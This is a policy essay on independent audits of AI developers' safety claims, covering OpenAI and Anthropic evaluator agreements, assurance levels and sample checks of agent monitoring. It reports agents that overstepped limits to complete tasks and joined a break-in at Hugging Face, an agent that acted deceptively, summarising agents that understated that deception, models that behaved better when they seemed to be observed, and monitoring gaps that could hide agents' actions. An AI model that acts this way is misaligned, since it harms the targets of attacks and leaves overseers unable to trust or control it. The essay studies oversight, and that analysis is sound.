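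This agrees with METR's finding in the spring that agents facing hard tasks would overstep to succeed, and with its warning that rogue deployments would soon become harder to stop. One incident is weak evidence for a forecast, and the July attack does not exactly match METR's definition of a rogue deployment. Still, METR identified the right kind of problem about two months before it became public.

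### Agents reading the work of agents

The three investigators had at most 18 person-days over six days, while a full INPO evaluation of a nuclear plant involves about 200 person-days on site. The investigators also had 70,000 messages to read. If they had only read messages for six eight-hour days, they would have had about seven seconds for each and no time for the agents' private reasoning.

The investigators therefore gave much of the reading to other AI agents, which they wrote have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Greenblatt said afterwards that the results were "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". OpenAI covered the cost of this analysis, which the investigators put at about $400,000 at list prices. The model they used most had played a minor part in the incident.

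In one case, an agent involved in the attack had done something plainly deceptive, but the agent that summarised its record did not make this clear. When the investigators asked another agent to look again, it suggested that the original summary may have been too harsh. The investigators found no specific sign that either of these two agents was understating the behaviour on purpose. But a person who read only their summaries would have got the wrong idea, and the investigators could check only a small part of the material themselves.

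They could not question the main model involved either, because OpenAI had shut it down and said that its own researchers had no access to it. This was a reasonable precaution, but it meant that nobody outside the company could put the model in a similar situation to see whether it did the same thing again.

The investigators had no remit to judge whether OpenAI had handled earlier warnings properly or whether its planned fixes were good enough, which are the questions a hospital surveyor would ask first after a death. They also could not explain how training had produced the behaviour. METR had argued in July that serious incidents deserve an inquiry into both what drove the misbehaviour and how training and working conditions gave rise to it, with independent researchers carrying out the inquiry or at least reviewing it. The August investigation covered only the first of those two questions.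 Greenblatt also acknowledged that researchers lack good ways to understand what large groups of agents are doing together, so more days on site would not have solved everything.

Some critics went too far in saying that OpenAI's control over access and redactions meant the investigation was not independent at all. METR stated that, except where its text noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, and the findings were unflattering to OpenAI. The fairer complaint is that OpenAI chose the questions, so even an honest account of one week in July can leave readers with no idea whether that week was unusual.

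A court may learn more than METR did, because litigation can force a company to hand over records, as it did after the salmonella outbreak in Georgia, while METR could see only what OpenAI agreed to show. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. He also blamed a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. OpenAI has yet to answer these allegations at trial, and nobody outside the case can say how serious the other 79 incidents were.

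### A long private report and a short public one

Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to test how well OpenAI monitors its internal agents. The researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI escorted them on site and lent them devices that never left the building. The researchers found several vulnerabilities that OpenAI had not known about, some of them serious.

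OpenAI told the two organisations that it had since fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting the safeguards it had in use, but they did not verify the fixes. Outsiders therefore have direct verification of the faults but only the company's statement that it repaired them, much as accreditors often accept a hospital's written evidence that it has corrected a breach. A second visit of a day or two might have been enough to check the repairs.

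OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had redacted. Some secrecy is reasonable because attackers could use a detailed list of weaknesses, but readers cannot tell whether the omitted details were dangerous or just embarrassing. The evaluators expected greater transparency in future.

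### "Employee-like access" at OpenAI

In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems, in response to a similar pledge that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had just made. Evaluators who work inside a developer for weeks or months are called embedded evaluators. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four groups, which it calls embedded assessors, and linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House accord.

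Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the main terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a commentary on the announcement. OpenAI says that, depending on the work, assessors may use saved versions of models from different stages of training, source code, training data, monitoring systems and technical documents, and talk to the researchers responsible. The four groups have different jobs.

- Apollo Research is sending a team of six for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice.
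- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. It will set its own priorities within the access agreed. OpenAI has also provisionally agreed to another assessment of its monitoring.
- Transluce will examine the tests that OpenAI uses to judge how well its models behave after training, and look for what those tests miss.
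- Goodfire, which specialises in analysing what happens inside a model, will help OpenAI to monitor and correct training runs. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings.

If Apollo's team works full time, it will have about 500 person-days, nearly 30 times as many as the July break-in received. The team will examine only four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert safeguards, that strong tests do not provoke them to try, that they have not tried during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did.

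OpenAI's documents could go some way towards supporting the claim about training, because Apollo can check whether the records of what the company rewarded contain the wrong incentive. To do this, Apollo will need to read the training data as well as descriptions of it. The documents are a much weaker guide to whether models have tried anything during internal use. Apollo will see the behaviour that OpenAI's monitoring flagged, but this will not include attempts that the monitoring missed. The only source for such an attempt might be an engineer who noticed something odd and mentioned it to a colleague.

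That makes the rules on talking to staff important. OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo may speak to. If anybody else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. An employee would need courage to pass on bad news about a manager this way. NPR quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read Slack, the company's internal messaging system. She thinks interviews matter because employees point out what an outsider has missed.

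Before publication, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. It cannot publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it by other means. For example, if an engineer says that a team skipped a planned safety test, Apollo could check the records for the test result and report that the test was skipped if the records support this. If they don't, and OpenAI declines to confirm the engineer's account, Apollo can say that OpenAI declined and that Apollo's conclusions are weaker as a result, but it can't publish the account itself.

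This rule is better than silence and makes some sense, since employees can be mistaken. But it lets the company decide whether an undocumented claim becomes public. Evaluators who rely on interviews to learn what the documents leave out will then have to find a document anyway.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to talk to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the assessors have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models the company's researchers use. This is probably true of the METR assessment in particular, since a company's largest training run is among the things it most wants to keep from competitors.

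None of this gives evaluators the access an employee has. Mother Jones notes that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be less extensive than the one METR proposed in October, in which evaluators would ideally have the same access as an employee studying similar questions. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.) Mowshowitz welcomes the programme, thinks the four groups are good choices and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them. But he concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge, and he sees OpenAI's emphasis on the White House accord, which asks for less, as a possible retreat from that pledge. This seems plausible, although a four-month pilot could also grow into what Altman promised. OpenAI could settle the question by giving a date for fulfilling the pledge.

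The groups also differ in how independent they are of the company. More than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter in September saying evaluators should not be owned or governed by frontier developers, do other significant business with them or accept payment that depends on the findings. Goodfire's position is the most awkward. According to a press report that Mowshowitz cites, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire refused, which shows some independence. But Mowshowitz thinks its work for OpenAI looks a lot like contract work, and helping to correct a training run is a different job from judging whether the company can train safely.

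### Six desks at Anthropic

Anthropic acted first and gave more access. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the evaluators as they would with a colleague working on the same risks.

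| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, summer 2026 | Apollo at OpenAI, announced in November | METR at Anthropic, announced in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | two people for three weeks | six people for four months | six people |
| Contact with staff | some technical staff | employees approved in advance; OpenAI must be involved with others | Anthropic encourages staff to share information |
| Publication | a broad summary | two reports | no approval needed for findings on risks, incidents and practices |
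| Redactions | OpenAI could redact, and the evaluators could not disclose what | OpenAI may ask for them, and Apollo may explain their effect | narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may object in public |

METR's team cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or, in general, the architecture of Anthropic's models. Anthropic fears that evaluators, who may also work for other companies, could leak the architecture, though it says it will try to share such details where the stakes justify it. The concern is reasonable, since METR now has people at both Anthropic and OpenAI. METR keeps the embedded team's work from colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. Evaluators can also be targets of theft. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models and had later probed its systems, but it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

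Six people are very few for a company of Anthropic's size, as Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs points out in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic had compared the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but Krell notes that banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of experience. He also expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with the volume of documents that comes with an employee's access. The July investigation suggests that he is right about the volume. It also suggests that embedded evaluators will have to hand much of their reading to AI agents, and so will need some way to check the agents' findings.

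Anthropic gives most of its other evaluators less access. NDTV reports that there are three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in this tier while it reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. METR is in the highest tier, with similar publication rights and much wider access. A statement that "outside evaluators" have reviewed Anthropic's safety could therefore refer to any of these levels of access, so a reader needs to know which tier the evaluator was in.

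Anthropic also still decides which outsiders get access to which models. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, the company did not give the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests new models, access to one of its latest models. British officials reportedly feared a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies. Nobody had confirmed Anthropic's reasons, and they may have been sound. METR's terms protect what it can publish about the systems it is allowed to see, but they give no rights to an evaluator Anthropic does not admit.

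## Which safety claims of an AI developer need direct verification

Outside evaluators work under such different terms that readers need a common way to compare their findings. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a four-step scale of AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for stating how much confidence an audit deserves. Several of these researchers work for evaluators, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and would gain from more demand for audits, although they are frank about what audits cannot detect.

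### What each level takes on trust

| Level | Time | Access | What the auditor takes on trust | Resistance to deception | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | a few weeks to a few months | queries to several versions of one system, some internal information | most of what the company states | none | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | months | part of the inner workings of key systems, samples of logs, incident history, staff from several departments | that the samples are typical and the company is not deceiving anyone | exposes sloppy work and selective reporting, but not a long cover-up | $1 million or more |
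| AAL-3 | several years | all models, staff and decisions, and internal messages about safety | that monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | exposes most concealment | several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | continuous | the same, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections | that nobody has an evasion method unknown to experts | meant to expose deliberate, well-funded cheating | several million dollars a year |

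Brundage and colleagues call the costs very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

Suppose a developer says it tests every new model for the ability to help with biological weapons before staff can use it. At AAL-1, an auditor could test one model but would have to take the company's word about the others. At AAL-2, the auditor would rerun some of the company's tests, read the records of release decisions and ask staff how they made them. This would probably expose careless testing, but not a model that the company had left off its list. At AAL-3, the auditor could follow every major training run as it happened, and would probably notice the missing model. AAL-4 is for readers who assume that the company will cheat if it can. Brundage and colleagues took the idea for this level from arms control, and think it might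 one day help to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

The level describes the auditor's confidence, not the company's safety. An auditor could conclude at AAL-3 that a developer's safeguards are very poor.

Real engagements don't fit neatly into one level. Apollo's four months at OpenAI are long enough for AAL-2. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, the team will see training results with the model's reasoning and can query versions saved partway through training. But OpenAI has limited the access to agreed claims, models and periods, whereas an AAL-3 auditor may examine anything. METR's access at Anthropic is closer to AAL-3, except that METR generally cannot see how the models are built. Auditors would inform readers better by stating a level for each claim rather than one for the whole company.

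### Why AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not ready

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 was very difficult at best and AAL-4 was infeasible. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon.

The main obstacle is establishing that the company has left nothing important out. An employee can switch off a safety feature, or carry a model out of a data centre on a USB stick, and leave little trace. One remedy is compute accounting, in which the developer explains how it used all its computing power. A company with 100,000 chips that accounted for 97 per cent of their use could still be using the equivalent of 3,000 chips for undisclosed training, and even 97 per cent is technically hard to achieve. Brundage and colleagues also suggest rewards for whistleblowers, which would need no new technology.

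High assurance also has to remain valid after an audit, but a developer can change a model's instructions, tools or filters in minutes. There is no agreement on how large a change should invalidate an audit. Automatic monitoring could detect some changes. Brundage and colleagues also mention auditors who work inside the company with an employee's access, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have since taken steps towards this.

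The third obstacle is secrecy, because the records that would prove a claim are often the ones a company most needs to protect. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried running tests inside sealed hardware, so that neither the tester nor the developer sees the other's secrets. They have done this only on small models not in commercial use. Cryptographic proofs could in theory confirm a fact about a model without revealing anything else, but they still need too much computing power to use on the largest models.

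### Auditing the auditors

Brundage and colleagues want lead auditors to hold no shares in the company they audit, to keep audits separate from consulting, and to observe cooling-off periods when moving between auditor and developer. No single client should provide a large part of an audit firm's income. The usual limit in other fields is 10 or 15 per cent of annual fees, but they suspect it would have to be higher for AI audits because there are so few frontier developers.

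Some safeguards for evaluators' independence are already in place. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cooling-off periods. Separation between evaluation and other business is harder to find. Accenture, which Anthropic pays to evaluate it, has run a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

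In *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) reserve the term "third-party" for assessors who have no contract with the organisation under review. By that definition, Accenture and most firms that companies call third-party auditors are second-party assessors.

Brundage and colleagues do not recommend a particular way to pay auditors, because there is little evidence on the alternatives, which include payment by insurers, a fund run by a regulator and a levy on the industry. They wanted progress on this by the end of 2026, but the Illinois law and the White House accord both let developers choose their own auditors.

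They also propose a body to oversee AI auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies to supervise the firms that audit American listed companies. It would be a private non-profit, with standards approved by government. It would accredit auditors, inspect their work, and be able to fine them or withdraw their accreditation. To limit capture, many of its board members would come from outside both AI and auditing, and several governments could appoint members.

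The more valuable part of the proposal is the power to inspect an auditor's work and penalise bad audits. False reports from qualified auditors in Gujarat suggest that accreditation alone would be a much weaker reform. Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 specialists, who mostly favoured accreditation but disagreed about who should provide it. Some found that standards narrowed what they could examine.

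### Six claims and the evidence for each

| Claim | Document review | Interviews on a visit | Direct verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named person can halt a release | who has the authority on paper, and whether anyone has used it | whether staff agree on who decides and would obey | whether the release software blocks a model without that person's approval |
| Staff can raise concerns safely | that a reporting channel and a rule against retaliation exist | whether staff trust them, if the auditor chooses whom to ask | what later happened to people who raised concerns |
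| The company ran its dangerous-capability tests as described | whether the method is sound and the conclusions follow | changes or shortcuts missing from the report | whether a rerun on the same model gives similar results |
| The company protects its model weights | who should have access, and by what rules | workarounds that staff use | who did have access, and whether hired attackers can get in |
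| The company monitors all internal agent use | what the monitoring should cover | exceptions that staff know about | whether sessions from an independent list appear in the monitoring records |
| Safeguards work | which safeguards exist, and the company's own results | weaknesses that worry the designers | whether specialists can defeat the safeguards now in use |

Documents and interviews can provide much of the evidence that a developer is able to halt a release. An engineer could demonstrate in an hour that the release software blocks an unapproved model. But no test can establish whether the person named to approve releases would refuse approval a week before a launch that investors expect. The best evidence is a record of past refusals, though a company that has never needed to refuse will have none.

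Interviews are the most important evidence on whether staff can raise concerns, and direct verification adds less than one might expect. Suppose 12 people raised concerns last year and three have since left, at a company where 15 per cent of staff leave each year. At that rate, the chance of at least three of any 12 employees leaving is about one in four, so the figures alone would not show whether raising concerns led to the departures. Private conversations with those 12 people would be more informative. Apollo can suggest employees to interview, but OpenAI decides who is interviewed, so Apollo's interviews would be poor evidence on this claim.

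Auditors need to rerun at least a sample of a developer's tests for dangerous capabilities. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, explains that outsiders who repeat a company's tests often find subtle faults, such as scoring errors or results that depend on the exact wording of a question. A review of the method alone would miss errors in carrying it out. Repeated results will rarely match exactly, because models answer differently each time. If a model completed 12 of 200 dangerous tasks in the company's test and 17 of 200 in the auditor's, the difference could easily be chance, but 40 of 200 would need explaining. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a planned six-week on-site review of a related question, how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating.

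Model weights are the numerical values that make up a trained model, and a thief who copied them could run the model without its safeguards. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have taken research secrets from at least two frontier developers, and warn that a company can guard its public product well but its research computers badly. An auditor should therefore compare the access logs of those computers with the list of people authorised to use them. A successful break-in by hired attackers would disprove a developer's claim that its weights are secure, but a failed attempt would show only that those attackers did not get in with the time and money they had.

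Tests of safeguards have the same limit. Attackers can split a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces and spread them over several accounts, so an auditor who tests one conversation at a time could judge the safeguards sound and miss their weakness to this attack.

Document review is better at disproving all six claims than at confirming them. A reviewer can learn from the documents alone that nobody has the authority to halt a release, or that the monitoring plan leaves out a whole department, and then no test is needed. If the documents look right, the auditor still has to check whether they describe what happens. In July, for example, OpenAI's 1,200 agents were isolated from one another on paper but not in practice.

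### Three hundred agent sessions

Outsiders can easily test a developer's claim that it monitors all its internal agents. An auditor needs a list of agent sessions from a source that the monitoring team does not control, such as the records of the computers that run the models. The auditor then draws 300 sessions at random and looks for each one in the monitoring records.

Suppose all 300 are there. The same calculation as for accident-free years then gives, for the unmonitored share p, an upper bound of

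p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

so the auditor can say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 1 per cent of the sessions on the list went unmonitored. This is the rule of three again, 3/300, but it is far more useful here than for disasters, because a developer produces thousands of sessions a day and very few catastrophes. The size of the company hardly matters, since 300 sessions give almost the same bound whether it runs 100,000 a month or ten million. If one of the 300 were missing, the bound would rise to about 1.6 per cent, and the auditor would have a specific session to investigate.

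The result depends on the list from which the auditor draws the 300 sessions. If the auditor draws them from the monitoring records, all 300 will be there, however many sessions the company failed to monitor. An incomplete list can also hide unmonitored sessions. Suppose 5 per cent of sessions run unmonitored on a research cluster that is missing from the list. All 300 drawn sessions could still be in the records, while the unmonitored share of all sessions could be as high as 6 per cent. Brundage and colleagues think auditors should draw negative conclusions when a company refuses access without good reason. That would be an appropriate response if a company refused to provide an independent list.

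The monitor can also miss part of a session that appears in the records. Reuters reports that outside testers of OpenAI's monitoring last summer found a flaw that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. The auditor should therefore also compare the actions within sessions. That takes longer, which is the best reason to use a sample. A computer can easily match session numbers, so the auditor might as well match them all.

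A serious incident is possible even if a sample correctly shows that fewer than 1 per cent of sessions escaped monitoring. At a developer with a million sessions a month, 1 per cent is 10,000 sessions. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. If 700 sessions in a million had escaped monitoring, a random sample of 300 would have had only a 19 per cent chance of including any of them. Lowering the bound to 0.1 per cent requires a sample of 3,000 sessions. The check is good at finding a department that nobody connected to the monitoring system, but poor at finding a small group of agents that avoid it.

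Outside experts disagree about how useful such samples are. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to observe a model when it does not think anyone is looking. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replied that random samples do not help anyone to anticipate new problems. Both are probably right, but about different claims. Sampling ordinary work is the right way to test whether monitoring covers everything, while deliberate attacks are the better way to test whether safeguards would withstand something new.

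### Reasons to settle for documents

Cost is the weakest reason against direct verification. The Illinois law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so an AAL-2 audit at $1 million would cost each of them less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. The burden would be much heavier for a start-up without that revenue. The time that a company's best engineers spend answering questions may cost more than the audit fee.

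Confidentiality is a better reason to limit direct verification. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, list seven security risks of letting evaluators in, including theft of the model, stolen passwords and access that people forget to withdraw. They drew on workshops with 39 experts, and Google supported the work. They say that developers restrict access because they fear these risks, which leaves evaluators without the information they need. They recommend precautions that fit the risks of each kind of access, rather than keeping evaluators out.

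Some direct checks also reveal less sensitive information than a document review does. An auditor matching 300 sessions needs session numbers and times, but not the model's weights, training data or architecture. A full written account of how the company protects its weights would be far more useful to a thief. The objection that direct checks expose sensitive information is strongest for checks that need the model itself, such as tests with the safeguards removed.

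Assessors are scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January that only a few hundred people worldwide worked full time on safety evaluations of frontier AI, including about 15 to 20 at Apollo and 21 to 50 at METR. They thought the field could cover most developers at the lower levels, but not at the highest. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team. The shortage is a reason to use specialists where documents are the weakest evidence, such as in testing safeguards against attacks, and to leave policies and meeting records to ordinary auditors.

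Methods also change quickly, and direct tests can mislead. In August, Transluce gave models the same tasks while varying who seemed to be asking. When the user appeared to work for an AI company, the answers tended to be more cautious and the reasoning longer and more critical, though the effects were small on average. Older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but Steinhardt told Krywko that newer ones no longer do so visibly. An evaluator may therefore see slightly better behaviour than usual, as hospital surveyors seem to. This weakens the case for relying on staged tests much more than the case for checking records of ordinary work.

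The Frontier Model Forum holds that outside assessments can complement a developer's internal safety processes but not replace them, because internal teams know their systems best. It also suggests that limited confirmation may be enough for models far from any dangerous threshold. Both points are reasonable, but neither implies that reading documents is as good as testing. The Forum's report concedes that documentation "represents intended designs rather than operational implementations". This concession carries more weight than the rest because the Forum represents the companies that evaluators would examine.

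*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, makes the opposite case. It argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where a model runs. Apollo Research too has an interest, since it announced its work inside OpenAI seven weeks after the paper. Its argument is convincing, and it applies to direct tests as much as to documents, because evaluators may test the finished model thoroughly and still be testing the wrong thing.

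Long stays inside a company can also weaken evaluators' independence. Chiodo warned that auditors who get a desk and go to staff drinks will find it hard to criticise people who have become friends, and Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". These are judgements, not findings from a study of embedded evaluators. One remedy would be to have someone from outside the company repeat part of the evaluators' work.

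### Accepting private audits and re-checking some

In a mixed design, a government or oversight body would accept audits by private firms but have a second team repeat a random sample of them. Medicare did this with its validation surveys, and Gujarat's engineers re-checked a fifth of the auditors' readings. Brundage and colleagues suggest that their oversight body could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, but this is still a proposal.

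The main difficulty in judging how reliable auditors are is that there are so few developers. Suppose ten developers each have one audit a year, and each audit contains 50 findings, such as "the monitoring covers the research cluster". If the oversight body repeated two audits in full, it would learn a lot about two companies but almost nothing about auditors in general. For about the same money, it could re-check ten findings from every audit, or 100 in all. If ten turned out to be wrong, the estimated error rate would be 10 per cent, with a plausible range of about 6 to 17 per cent.

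Re-checking findings also catches a careless auditor more often than repeating whole audits. If five of an auditor's 50 findings are wrong, a random ten has a 69 per cent chance of including at least one of them, compared with a 20 per cent chance that the body picks that audit to repeat in full. But re-checking is no better at catching an auditor who got 49 findings right and hid one serious problem, because the chance of picking that finding is still 20 per cent. The body should therefore always re-check the few findings that matter most, such as those on weights, monitoring and safeguards, and choose the rest at random.

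How much this deters auditors depends on the penalty. Suppose that reporting a serious fault would cost the auditor a client worth $1 million a year for three years. If the chance of a re-check is 20 per cent and the second team finds the fault 70 per cent of the time, an auditor who hides the fault has a 14 per cent chance of being caught. Reporting it is then the better financial choice only if the penalty is above $3 million/0.14, or about $21 million. A penalty that large could bankrupt a small audit firm, but the firm might still take the risk. If the body always re-checked that finding, the penalty would need to be only about $4.3 million, and losing accreditation might well cost the auditor that much.

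AI developers are in one way easier to re-check than hospitals. The Joint Commission could argue that a ward had changed in the 60 days before the state team arrived. A developer can keep the logs and the exact version of the model that the auditor tested, so that the second team examines the same evidence. A rule would have to require developers to keep this evidence in a form that nobody could edit.

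A second team's re-check would share other weaknesses of the original audit. Two teams that use the same test will make the same mistake, as the nuclear industry and its regulator did about corrosion at Davis-Besse, so the second team should sometimes use a different method. The second team would also come from the same small pool of experts, many of whom have worked with each other or for the developers. More outsiders would have access, though a re-checker who sees ten findings needs far less access than the original auditor.

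Re-checks also need to affect the auditors. Medicare's second inspections rarely had consequences for them, whereas auditors in Gujarat could earn a bonus for accuracy. From 2028, Illinois officials will receive audit reports on the largest developers and could choose findings to re-check, but they would need their own experts and a way to penalise auditors whose findings proved wrong.
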